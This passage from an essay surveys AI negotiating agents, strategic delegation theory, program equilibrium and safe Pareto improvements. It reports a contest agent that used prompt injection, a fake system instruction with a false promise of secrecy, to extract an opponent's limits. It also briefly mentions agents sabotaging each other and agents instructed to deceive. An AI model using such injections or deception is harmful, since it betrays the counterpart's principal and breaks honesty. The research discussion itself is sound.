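Dominance was less consistently linked to better results. Dominant agents tended to get a larger share of the gains when bargaining over the chair, but not in the earlier round over the table. Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominance also raised the risk of a breakdown. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. But their main analysis found no significant link between dominance and the deal rate in any of the four exercises.

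The most extreme agents fit the idea that toughness can backfire. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), one participant told an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that only winning mattered. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to win much. An agent called "Therapist 2.0" did well. Its author had told it to build rapport above all, and then to use everything it had learned to get as much as possible out of the deal.

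These are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. Warmth and dominance together explained about 1% or less of the variation in what agents earned from individual negotiations. The contest also gave credit for speed and for making a good impression on the other side, as rated by other AI agents, so participants were not trying only to win the best terms. Each negotiation was separate, so a ruthless agent's reputation could not affect its later negotiations.

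One of the most successful agents at winning value for itself used prompt injection, a trick that would be unlikely to work on a person. It sent the other agent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from its opening position to its best and final one, and assured it that the answers would stay hidden. In the bicycle sale, a seller's agent that learned the buyer's limit of $70 this way could hold out for $69 and take almost the whole gain. The buyer would then have a control problem, because their agent revealed the limit it should have protected. But the agent that used the trick ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left.

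An agent can also win a large share without reducing the joint value. The agent that earned the most points from the contracts first worked through its goals, the other side's likely priorities and the terms at which it would walk away, in notes it kept hidden. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value, and its counterparts gave it the second-highest satisfaction score in the contest.

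### What did the agents inherit?

An agent may carry over its owner's skill as well as their preferences, so that a person who writes clear instructions gets better terms than one who doesn't. *Agentic Interactions* (2025), by the economists Imas, Lee and Misra, found that people's demographic characteristics and prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform. Anthropic notes that its own results are in some tension with these findings.

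The contest supports the point about prompting. The agents used the same model and faced the same opponents, differing only in their instructions, but their average gains from the chair negotiations ranged from $9.80 to $49.13. In Anthropic's markets, by contrast, the choice of model mattered more than the instructions.

The way people gave their instructions may explain the contrast. Contestants tested and revised their prompts, and Vaccaro and colleagues told the model to forget everything it knew about negotiation and rely only on what the contestant had written. Anthropic's employees mentioned their wishes in a short chat, and their agents could fall back on the model's default behavior. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly, but if it is correct, an owner who leaves the bargaining style to the model gets the style its developer chose, while one who writes a full strategy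 gives the agent more of their own skill.

Some differences between owners did affect the results in the first market, where a high asking price seems to have helped sellers more than a tough manner did.

The agents in all three experiments took on their owners' opposing interests in some form. Every bargain over a price was a small conflict, and Opus won more of these for its owners at the expense of people who had Haiku. The ruthless book traders did slightly better than the cooperative ones. In the contest, rivalry also affected people's instructions to their agents. After the first round, Vaccaro and colleagues showed participants how their agents had performed compared with others. The 157 who entered both rounds then made their instructions less warm and more dominant on average, although warmth was associated with better results in the final.

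None of this was as serious as the sabotage Anthropic saw when its agents fought over one codebase. But the markets gave the agents little to fight about. Half the items in the first market sold for $12 or less, and all the participants were volunteers from the same company who would see one another again. A faithful agent for someone who wants to be thought of as nice should make concessions. The agents' mildness may therefore have been another trait they inherited from the people they represented, and it is weak evidence of how they would bargain for strangers or firms. Anthropic expects that agents working for companies could face very different incentives.

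Unequal bargaining power could also change the results. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers who ran the contest, says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay at the table however badly the other behaves. For example, a tenant with nowhere else to live cannot punish a landlord's ruthless agent by walking away.

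AI agents might reduce such inequalities or add to them. According to NDTV Profit, Vaccaro thinks they could give people who cannot afford a professional negotiator nearly the same expertise. But if only wealthy people and organisations can get the best agents, those already in a stronger position will gain a further advantage.

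## Can a principal do better by giving its agent a different objective?

If rivals know an agent's objective before they act, its principal may gain by anticipating their response and giving the agent an objective different from the principal's own. Economists call this strategic delegation.

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) traces the idea back at least to the economist Thomas Schelling's work of 1960, and illustrates it with a game in which one player makes an offer and the other accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts a low offer, the proposer gets $5 and the responder $1. An accepted high offer reverses these amounts, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept a low offer because $1 is better than nothing, so the proposer makes a low offer.

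Suppose the responder instead hires an agent whose contract pays only for rejecting a low offer or accepting a high one. A proposer who has seen the contract will make the high offer. The responder then gets $5 minus the cost of the agent, and so gains if the agent costs less than $4.

The threat works because this agent, unlike the responder, would turn down a low offer. The responder must also be unable to change the agent's contract. If the responder could react to a low offer by telling the agent to accept it, the proposer would have no reason to offer more. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* summarises Schelling as arguing that an agent with irreversible instructions can serve as a commitment device.

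### Rewarding managers for sales

John Vickers applied the idea to competing firms in 1985, and two papers developed it in 1987. In one of them, *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd asked why an owner who wants only profit might pay a manager to pursue something else.

Suppose two firms make the same product and each decides how much to produce. The price falls as their total output rises. If Firm 1 makes q₁ units and Firm 2 makes q₂, each unit sells for 12 − q₁ − q₂ more than it cost to make, so Firm 1's profit is q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂). Firm 1's best reply to q₂, the output that maximizes its profit, is (12 − q₂)/2 units.

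Firm 2's best reply has the same form, so in equilibrium each firm makes 4 units. The margin on each unit is 12 − 8 = 4, and each firm earns 16. If the firms formed a cartel, each would make only 3 units and earn 18.

Suppose Firm 1's owner also rewards its manager for sales, so that the manager acts as if each unit earned an extra 3. The manager's best reply becomes (12 + 3 − q₂)/2. In the new equilibrium, Firm 1 makes 6 units and Firm 2 makes 3. Firm 2 cuts back because Firm 1's extra output lowers the price. The margin falls to 3, so Firm 1 earns 18 and Firm 2 earns 9. The bonus need not raise Firm 1's wage bill, since the owner can reduce the manager's fixed pay by the same amount.

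Firm 2's owner has the same incentive. If Firm 2's bonus is s₂ per unit, Firm 1's best bonus is (12 − s₂)/4, so both owners choose 2.4. Each manager then makes 4.8 units, the margin falls to 2.4, and each firm earns 11.52. The table shows the profits if each owner either adds a bonus of 2.4 or rewards profit alone.

| | Firm 2 rewards profit only | Firm 2 also rewards sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 rewards profit only** | 16 each | Firm 1: 10.24, Firm 2: 17.92 |
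| **Firm 1 also rewards sales** | Firm 1: 17.92, Firm 2: 10.24 | 11.52 each |

The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both end up rewarding sales. Customers gain because they buy 9.6 units instead of 8 and pay less for each. Fershtman and Judd also found that when one firm has lower costs, the bonuses shift production towards it, which makes the market more efficient.

The owner could try to get the same result by ordering the manager to make 6 units, but a fixed order would prevent the manager from responding to demand, which the owner can't yet predict. A bonus changes the manager's aim but still lets the manager decide how much to make. Fershtman and Judd note that if there were no uncertainty and both owners could fix their output, the ordinary outcome of 4 units each would again be an equilibrium. A rival bound to make 4 units would not cut back in response to a bonus.

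The order of moves also matters. If Firm 1 chooses its output first and neither owner pays a bonus, Firm 1 earns 18 and Firm 2 earns 9. If the owners can announce bonuses beforehand, Firm 1's profit falls to 8 and Firm 2's rises to 12. Firm 2's bonus leads Firm 1 to produce less, but Firm 1 gains nothing from a bonus of its own because its manager already allows for Firm 2's response. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) extends this result to any number of firms that choose in turn, with delegation helping those that commit late and hurting those that commit early.

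### When firms compete on price

The effect reverses if the firms set prices and their products differ a little, so a firm with a higher price keeps some of its customers. Suppose each firm sells 33 − m + r/2 units, where m is its margin per unit and r is its rival's. If both managers maximise profit, each sets a margin of 22, sells 22 units and earns 484. A cartel would set both margins at 33 and earn 544.5 per firm.

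An owner can now gain by making the manager less eager to sell. Suppose the owner charges the manager 3 for every unit sold, which makes the manager prefer a higher price. The table gives the profits to the nearest whole number.

| | Firm 2 rewards profit only | Firm 2 also penalises sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 rewards profit only** | 484 each | Firm 1: 502, Firm 2: 486 |
| **Firm 1 also penalises sales** | Firm 1: 486, Firm 2: 502 | 504 each |

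Using the penalty is profitable for an owner whatever the other owner does, and this time both firms gain from it. If only Firm 1 uses it, Firm 2 responds by raising its margin from 22 to 22.4, and this small increase more than makes up for the customers that Firm 1 loses. Firm 2 gains even more, because its price stays below Firm 1's.

Owners want different managers in the two markets because rivals respond differently. When firms choose quantities, a rival produces less if it faces an aggressive manager, so owners want aggressive managers, and customers benefit from lower prices. When firms choose prices, a rival raises its price if it faces a gentle manager, so owners want gentle ones, and customers pay more. Sklivas (1987) also concludes, in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, that delegation brings firms that choose quantities closer to perfect competition and firms that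 choose prices closer to collusion.

With more firms, each one has less influence over the rest. Fershtman and Judd proved that when firms compete on quantity, managers' incentives approach plain profit maximization as the number of firms grows. A monopolist also has no reason to distort its manager's incentives, since it has no rival to influence. Strategic delegation therefore matters most in markets with a few large competitors.

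### A small weight on the rival's profit

In the price game, Low is dominant for an agent that cares only about its own firm's profit, so a small bonus or penalty changes nothing. But suppose each owner tells its agent to maximise its own firm's profit plus 0.3 times the rival's. If both agents pick High, each scores 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 13. The full set of scores is as follows:

| | Firm B's agent picks High | Firm B's agent picks Low |
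|---|---|---|
| **Firm A's agent picks High** | A's agent scores 13, B's agent scores 13 | A's agent scores 5.6, B's agent scores 12.6 |
| **Firm A's agent picks Low** | A's agent scores 12.6, B's agent scores 5.6 | A's agent scores 6.5, B's agent scores 6.5 |

If its rival plays High, an agent now scores 13 by playing High and 12.6 by playing Low. If its rival plays Low, it scores 5.6 by playing High and 6.5 by playing Low. Each agent therefore does best by matching the other, so both playing High is an equilibrium. In that equilibrium each firm earns 10 instead of 5, even though neither owner cares about the other firm.

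Suppose Firm A's owner now resets its agent's weight to 0, hoping to undercut. If Firm B's agent can see the weight, it will expect Firm A's agent to pick Low and will pick Low too. Firm A's profit falls from 10 to 5, so its owner has no reason to make the change.

If the weights are hidden, Firm B's agent still expects High and picks High, and Firm A earns 12. Firm B's owner can reason the same way. Once both owners have reset their agents, the firms pick Low again and earn 5 each.

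A larger weight would not be safer. With a weight of 0.5, High is dominant, as it was for the owner who valued the rival's profit at half their own. Firm A's owner could then openly reset its own agent's weight to 0 and still collect 12. Visible weights protect the firms only if they lie between 0.25 and about 0.43, where an agent answers High with High and Low with Low.

Even visible weights do not guarantee High prices. With weights of 0.3, both agents charging Low is still an equilibrium, since neither would raise its price alone. The owners would need a way to make their agents expect High from each other. They might also never adopt the weights, because an owner gains nothing by switching while its rival's agent is purely selfish.

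Other contracts can remove this uncertainty. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai proved in *Observable Contracts* (1991) that when everyone knows the agents' contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, can become the only equilibrium of their delegation game. But a contract that rewards a manager for a competitor's profit may be illegal, since its obvious use is to help firms collude. This is partly why Fershtman and Judd left such contracts out of their 1987 model.

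### Does a secret contract change anything?

In the quantity market, the benefit of the bonus also depends on the rival knowing about it. If Firm 2 did not know about Firm 1's bonus of 3 and went on making 4 units, Firm 1's manager would make 5.5 and the firm would earn 13.75, less than the 16 it earned without the bonus. Fershtman and Judd assumed that managers know one another's contracts, arguing that firms seldom change such contracts, so managers who compete repeatedly would learn them.

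But many real contracts are private. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argued that a secret contract cannot serve as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of managing an agent, such as getting it to work hard, and that principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Under these conditions, delegation does not change the Nash equilibrium outcomes. The price game has only one equilibrium, so secret contracts would leave both firms at Low.

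Katz thought that real principals and agents typically would not meet these conditions. An owner might pay a sales bonus only because salespeople would otherwise be lazy. If rivals know that every firm in the industry has this problem, they can expect aggressive selling without reading any contract, so the bonus commits the firm to it as a side effect.

Others may also discover a secret contract. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) found that unobserved delegation can still help a principal, depending partly on how likely others are to observe it and whether the game can repeat. In the price game, suppose Firm B's agent has a chance p of discovering that Firm A's owner has reset its agent to 0. The owner can then expect 5p + 12(1 − p), which is less than 10 if p is more than 2/7, so a 29% chance of discovery would be enough to deter the change.

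Koçkesen and Ok studied a case in which the rival can see that a principal has hired an agent but not what the contract says. In their offer game, the responder can hire either a tough agent, which holds out for the high offer, or a weak one, which accepts anything. Hiring a weak agent would leave the responder worse off, with the same $1 as before and an agent to pay. A proposer who meets an agent can therefore infer that it is tough and make the high offer.

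The inference is reasonable, but the proposer need not make it. In another equilibrium, the responder hires nobody because the proposer would treat hiring an agent as a mistake and keep making low offers. Koçkesen and Ok consider this equilibrium implausible because people rarely hire an agent by accident, and they show that a stricter test of what players may believe rules it out.

This result has limits that matter for AI. It assumes that only one side can delegate and that the principal and agent cannot renegotiate their contract. The original game must also have another Nash equilibrium that is better for the principal than the outcome without an agent. The offer game has one, in which the proposer makes the high offer for fear of a rejection, but the price game does not. The signal also works only if the agent is an unnecessary expense. If an AI agent is cheap and saves its owner an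 hour of haggling, even a weak agent is worth using, so the other side learns little about how tough the agent is from the fact that it is being used.

### Private prompts

A firm that deploys a language model usually gives it standing instructions in a system prompt, which outsiders do not normally see. These instructions are closer to Katz's secret contracts than to the publicly known pay schemes in the 1987 papers, and the firm can rewrite the prompt in seconds. If a firm announced that its pricing agent puts weight on its rival's profit, the rival would have little reason to believe it. Publishing the prompt would not be enough unless the firm could also prove that the agent was still using it.

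*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (2025) treats the choice of prompt as a move in a game and defines an equilibrium as a pair of prompts such that neither player would gain by rewriting only its own. In a single round of the price game, two prompts that set the weights at 0.3 are not an equilibrium if the agents cannot see each other's prompts. Firm A could gain by rewriting its prompt, because Firm B's agent would still pick High. If each agent can see the other's prompt, Firm B's agent will change its choice when Firm A's prompt changes, so the pair can be an equilibrium.

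In markets where firms meet repeatedly, a prompt shapes how an agent responds over time. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) treats choosing a seller's prompt as choosing a policy, a rule that sets the agent's next price based on past prices. A rival that never sees the prompt can still learn how the agent responds by studying those prices, much as Fershtman and Judd expected managers to learn. This works only if the firm keeps the same prompt long enough for past prices to be informative.

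Outsiders may also discover private instructions by talking to the agent. *Loyal Agents* (2026) defines loyalty partly as preventing other parties from inferring the principal's private information in ways they can exploit. But in strategic delegation, a principal may want others to learn some of that information. A bicycle buyer should hide that they would pay $70, but would benefit if the seller learned that their agent must reject any price above $50. The seller would still have to wonder whether the buyer had planted the instruction.

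A principal may be able to commit itself better through its choice of model than through its prompt. Grok 4.20, for example, kept overpaying in Huynh and colleagues' climate game even when its stated goal was its own cash. A principal that uses such a model cannot easily instruct it to be selfish. If rivals know which model the principal uses and how that model behaves, the model's trained disposition could work like a contract that rivals can see, even though the principal did not write it.

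But the owner can still change models. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) describes this as a two-layer game in which each deployer picks a model from a set of options, and the chosen models then play the underlying game against each other. A deployer's result also includes the cost of running its model. In the price game, a firm whose rival used a reliably cooperative model would want to switch to one that undercuts, unless the rival's agent would notice the switch and respond.

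### Misleading one's own agent

A rival can respond to an agent's objective without knowing what it is. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies software agents that play the same game many times and learn from the results to minimise regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned by always making the single choice that was best in hindsight. Advertisers, for example, tell an agent what a click is worth to them and leave it to bid in thousands of auctions.

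An agent optimises for whatever its user tells it, and Kolumbus and Nisan show that telling it the truth is often not the user's best policy. In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce, and with a change of units it is the same as the market described above. Suppose a unit costs 12 to make and the price is 24 − Q, so the margin is again 12 − Q. If both owners report their true cost, their agents learn to make 4 units each, and each firm earns 16.

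If Firm 1's owner tells its agent that a unit costs only 9, the agent learns to make 6. Firm 2's agent never sees the false report, but it sees the effect of the extra output and learns to make 3. Firm 1 earns 18 at its true cost. When both owners misreport, they settle on a reported cost of 9.6, and each earns 11.52. Each owner earns the same profit as when both reward sales, but neither has to publish a contract, because each agent learns from the other's behaviour.

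Misreporting can also leave both sides better off. In another example, one user has a dominant choice and would earn 2 if both users were honest. By greatly exaggerating the value of one outcome, this user can make their agent pick the inferior option half the time. The other agent then learns to respond in a way that raises the first user's payoff to almost 3.5. If the second user also misreports, the two users earn close to 3 and 4, and both do better than with honest reports.

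The gains can also cancel out. Kolumbus and Nisan analysed a version of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. With honest reports, the users average 0.20 and 0.33 per round. The first user can raise its average to 0.33 if it alone misreports, but once both have settled on their best reports, they are back at their honest averages. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that the gains cancel out like this in every two-choice game of this kind.

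In the price game, an owner cannot gain by lying. Both agents have a dominant choice, so if Firm B's owner is honest, its agent will learn to pick Low whatever Firm A's agent does, and Firm A's owner can then do no better than Low. Learning does, however, help protect weights of 0.3 once they are in place. If Firm A's owner secretly resets its agent's weight to 0, Firm A will earn 12 only until Firm B's agent learns to match its Low prices.

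How long that takes can matter a great deal to the owners, who may be able to influence it. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) studied firms that choose how fast their pricing algorithms learn. The algorithms start out likely to pick High and gradually shift to Low, at a speed that depends partly on how much more Low would earn. In the price game, Low earns 2 more than High against a High rival and 3 more against a Low one. So if Firm A's algorithm shifts to Low sooner, Firm B's algorithm has more to gain from Low and shifts faster too.

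An owner may therefore prefer an algorithm that learns more slowly. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues analyzed a similar game in which both algorithms begin with a 90% chance of picking High. If the rival's learning speed is 1, the owner earns most with a speed of about 0.91. They prove that for some payoffs and starting points, both firms choose moderate speeds in equilibrium. Prices still end up at Low, but customers pay more in the meantime. In games where undercutting a High rival gains more than matching a Low one, each firm instead wants the fastest algorithm it can get.

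These results are about simple learning rules, and Kolumbus and Nisan's theorems describe what happens after very many rounds. A language model that negotiates a single contract has no time to learn in this way. Its principal may still gain by giving it a false report, but the reason would be that the model serves the principal badly.

Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, proves that the most a principal can gain by misreporting its objective equals the gap between what its agent achieves after an honest report and the best it could achieve after any report. Honesty is therefore optimal exactly when it already leads the agent to take the best action that any report could induce. The rivals' agents do not change their behaviour in this setting, so any gain comes from correcting the principal's own agent, which is a control problem. In the quantity market, by contrast, the agent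 was already playing a best reply, and the gain came from changing the rival's output.

Suppose an agent always bids the value that its principal reports. The item is worth 100 to the principal, and the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the winner pays its own bid, an honest report leads to a bid of 100, which wins but earns nothing. A report of 50 wins half the time and earns 50 when it does, for an average of 25. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, honesty is best. For learning agents, Kolumbus and Nisan found that honesty is best when the winner pays its own bid, but not when it pays the second-highest bid. A principal therefore cannot tell from the auction's rules alone whether to be honest with its agent.

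Dube also tested language models from five providers as bidding agents. With every model, principals who reported the item's value honestly gained less than they could have, and they could make up the difference by overstating it. But Dube had held the agents' bids down with a cap, so the test does not show how often overstating the value would benefit principals who use ordinary commercial agents.

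A false report can also cause trouble outside the game the principal designed it for. Suppose the agent that believes a unit costs 9 also handles special orders, and a new customer offers 10 per unit. The agent will accept, and the firm will lose 2 on every unit.

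## When can agents reach agreements that their principals could not?

Both owners in the price game would promise to charge High if each could be sure that the other would keep the promise. People struggle to give this assurance because nobody can inspect another person's intentions. But a firm can inspect a rival's program before it runs, and its own program can base its choice on the rival's code. Agents may also have a reputation that their principals lack, or bargain with so little effort that negotiating becomes worthwhile.

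### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, studied players who submit programs instead of choosing actions. A shared computer runs the programs. Each program can read the others because a program is both a set of instructions and a file, a point Tennenholtz takes from John von Neumann. In a program equilibrium, no player would gain by replacing only its own program. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit a 1988 article by Howard with introducing the concept.

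Suppose both firms in the price game submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, pick High. Otherwise, pick Low." The programs match, so both agents pick High and each firm earns 10. If Firm A submits a different program, Firm B's agent picks Low and Firm A earns at most 5. Neither firm gains by changing its program, so both prices stay High even though the game has only one round and no court enforces the arrangement.

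Low is still Firm A's best reply to any fixed price, but Firm B's price is no longer fixed, because it would change if Firm A changed its own program.

Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any combination of choices, including random ones, that gives each player at least the amount the others could hold it down to. In the price game that amount is 5. The programs could therefore have Firm A toss a coin between High and Low while Firm B always picks High. Firm A would average 11 and Firm B only 6, but Firm B would accept this because the alternative is 5. Two programs that always pick Low are also an equilibrium. Reading each other's code can therefore let the firms enforce an agreement, but they still have to choose which one.

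Exact matching is also fragile, because an extra space or a renamed variable makes two files different. Firms that wrote the same rule independently would both end up at Low. To avoid this, they would have to agree on the exact text beforehand.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed programs that respond to what a rival's program does, however its code is written. Suppose a program picks High 5% of the time and otherwise simulates the rival's program playing against it and copies the rival's choice. If both firms use such programs, each simulation contains another, but the chain ends as soon as one of them randomly picks High. This takes about 20 steps on average, and every earlier step then copies that choice, so both firms pick High. A rival that always picks Low earns only 5.35 on average, so it would do better to cooperate. Against such a rival, the random 5% costs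 the program's owner 0.15 on average.

Another kind of program picks High only if it can prove that its rival will do the same. When both programs use this rule, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that suitably written programs do find the proof, even though the rule seems circular. In other designs, the agents have less access to each other and learn only how similar they are.

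### Can language models use this kind of transparency?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could understand strategic code. They gave models 239 human-written programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had them predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

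OpenAI's o4-mini was correct on about 88% of the programs when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and on about 84% when they scrambled all the names. GPT-4o Mini was correct only about half the time when it had to answer immediately, but 80% of the time on the original code when it could reason step by step. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

Occasional misjudgements need not ruin an agreement between agents. Suppose each agent in the price game picks High if it judges that its rival's program is cooperative, and each judgement has an independent 12% chance of being wrong. Two firms with such agents average 9.29 each. If one firm switches to a program that always picks Low, its rival's agent will mistake that program for a cooperative one 12% of the time, and the firm that switched will average 5.84. Cooperation remains worthwhile until the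 error rate reaches about 40%.

This calculation may be too optimistic, since a dishonest firm would write its program to be misread, and the programs in the test were not written to deceive. They also faced an unconditional cooperator, which is easier to reason about than an opponent that also reads code.

The second experiment was closer to a contest. Agents built on the open model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, and each program could read its opponent's code while running. They played ten games of ten rounds each. After each game, the agents saw the results and the opponent's code and could rewrite their own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

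All three types generally did best against the agents that avoided exploitation. The other two types exploited these agents only moderately, and the deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. The researchers also simulated a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the non-exploitative or the deceptive type could take over and persist. In a game where players collect coins on a grid and can make each other lose points by taking the wrong colour, the plain payoff maximisers always took over.

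It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, and many came to rely on copying the opponent's last move, which requires only a record of play. Repeated play can sustain cooperation even when agents cannot see each other's code, and this experiment involved a lot of repetition. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier study in which agents that learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation even though they could see each other's strategies.

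*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) independently proposed using language models as approximate interpreters of one another's programs. Such interpreters can make mistakes, but Tennenholtz's proof assumes that the comparison of programs never fails.

### Making a clash less costly

Enforcement helps little if the parties cannot agree on what to enforce. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) proposes a way to reduce the harm from disagreement without settling who should get what.

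In the Demand Game, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each can raise an army or stay unarmed, and can demand the desert or yield it. In the table, Aliceland's payoff comes first.

| | Bobbesia: armed, demands | Bobbesia: armed, yields | Bobbesia: unarmed, demands | Bobbesia: unarmed, yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland: armed, demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
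| **Aliceland: armed, yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Aliceland: unarmed, demands** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland: unarmed, yields** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

A country does worse unarmed than armed whatever its rival does, so both will arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war and each gets −3. Each government leaves the decision to a delegate it trusts, but two excellent delegates might still both demand the desert.

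The governments could agree on a fixed settlement, such as both yielding. But if each expects its rival to back down, each expects a payoff of 2. No outcome gives both countries 2, so there is no settlement that both would prefer. Governments might also pretend to be this confident to get better terms.

Instead, they jointly give their delegates new instructions. Each delegate must stay unarmed, and must score the outcome in which both demand as −3, although it is really worth 1 to each country. The delegates then see these scores:

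| | Bobbesia's delegate demands | Bobbesia's delegate yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland's delegate demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland's delegate yields** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

These are the same scores that the delegates faced when both countries were armed. Each delegate should therefore demand or yield just as it would have with an army. The only difference is that if both demand, each country gets 1 instead of −3. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves neither country worse off, however the delegates would have played.

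In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each delegate makes its demand with probability 1/4, so both demand and war breaks out one time in 16. In this case, the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. But the governments can tell that the change is safe without knowing these odds.

Neither government can safely go first, because an unarmed country loses 5 to an armed one. So each government makes its delegate's new instructions depend on the other's, as in program equilibrium. If the rival's instructions are not analogous, the delegate makes an armed demand, and the rival can then get at most 0.

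The improvement depends on two assumptions about the delegates. The first is that they never choose an option that is always worse than another, and that removing such options does not affect their other choices. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the scores. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider both assumptions mild, but point out that the first becomes implausible if the delegates can make further commitments or play repeatedly. The second can fail if the names affect how delegates play. For example, a delegate might be more willing to make a demand when a clash would involve two unarmed leaders than when it would involve two armies, even if the scores are the same.

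Language models could easily violate the second assumption. A model that ignores its stated goal, as Grok 4.20 did in the climate game, might not treat a harmless clash as if it were a war. The governments would need to test a model for this before relying on it.

Sometimes one principal can make the change alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two robots that share a resource. Robot 1 can steal from it and Robot 2 can guard it. By default, both do so, which slows them down. If Robot 1's owner credibly forbids theft, Robot 2 has no reason to guard. The robots also have to choose which of two projects to work on, and Robot 1's owner adjusts Robot 1's scores so that this choice stays the same. Both owners then do better whichever projects the robots choose.

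### Improvements with payments

In the Demand Game, the delegates must treat an outcome as worse than it is. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how payments can avoid this. Its example is a version of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 8 and Player 2 0. Player 2 would never do this unprompted, because swerving always gives them a higher payoff.

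The players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper first and let the result determine what they do.

| What the players write | What they then do | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Player 1 writes "dare" | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Only Player 2 writes "dare" | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | Player 2 concedes and Player 1 pays 4 | 4 | 4 |
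| Both write "dare" | They draw lots, and both dare with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise | −2 | −2 |

Each payoff has moved halfway towards 5, so the new game has the same structure as the old one. Nobody does worse than before in any outcome.

The remaining risk of a crash is deliberate. If the players replaced that risk with a safe result worth 4 to each, each would do better to write "dare" whatever the other wrote, and they would no longer be playing the same game.

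In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments made safe improvements considerably more common and larger. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on the game's result, a safe improvement exists in almost every game that is not a pure conflict. The payoffs in the randomly generated games, like those in Sourbut and colleagues' simulations, may not resemble the payoffs in real disputes.

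The same reasoning could help someone who sets the rules for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers an outsider who decides which of several games two people will play, without knowing how they would play any of them.

### Why a party might refuse a safe improvement

Agreeing to an improvement can be risky even if it is safe for everyone once adopted. If Aliceland knows a clash will be harmless, it may replace its delegate with one that always demands. Bobbesia's delegate, still acting as if a clash meant war, may yield more often. Bobbesia could then end up worse off than if it had refused the new instructions.

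The Center on Long-Term Risk examines this problem in a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. One proposed safeguard is participation independence, which means that an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other side joins the arrangement. Some researchers want a stricter condition, because the prospect of a less damaging conflict can still lead an agent that meets this one to demand more. For example, an agent might demand 60% of a resource whether or not its rival joins, but it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the rival would refuse.

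The parties may also prefer different safe improvements, which gives them something new to fight over. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study programs that "renegotiate" by replacing a clash between the original programs with an outcome that is better for both. For example, two states could bargain as hard as before but let a simulated war decide the result if the talks fail. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni and colleagues identified conditions under which each agent would choose to take part. One is that agents can verify how a rival's program would have responded to other programs, not just what it actually does.

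### Contracts and mediators

An ordinary contract works somewhat like a program that reads its rival's code. As *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out, each party's promise to honour the contract depends on the other's promise. If the contract takes effect only when both have signed, neither party risks being bound alone by signing first.

A firm may not even need its rival to sign an agreement. Suppose each firm in the price game publicly guarantees to match any lower price. If Firm A cuts its price, Firm B's price falls too, so Firm A earns 5 instead of 12. Neither firm can gain by undercutting the other, so both can keep their prices High at their customers' expense.

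Contracts between agents could be quick and cheap to write, but they can cover only what someone can check. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain where anyone can verify them. Such a program could hold a deposit and release it when a recorded payment arrives, but it would need outside information to determine whether a country had raised an army.

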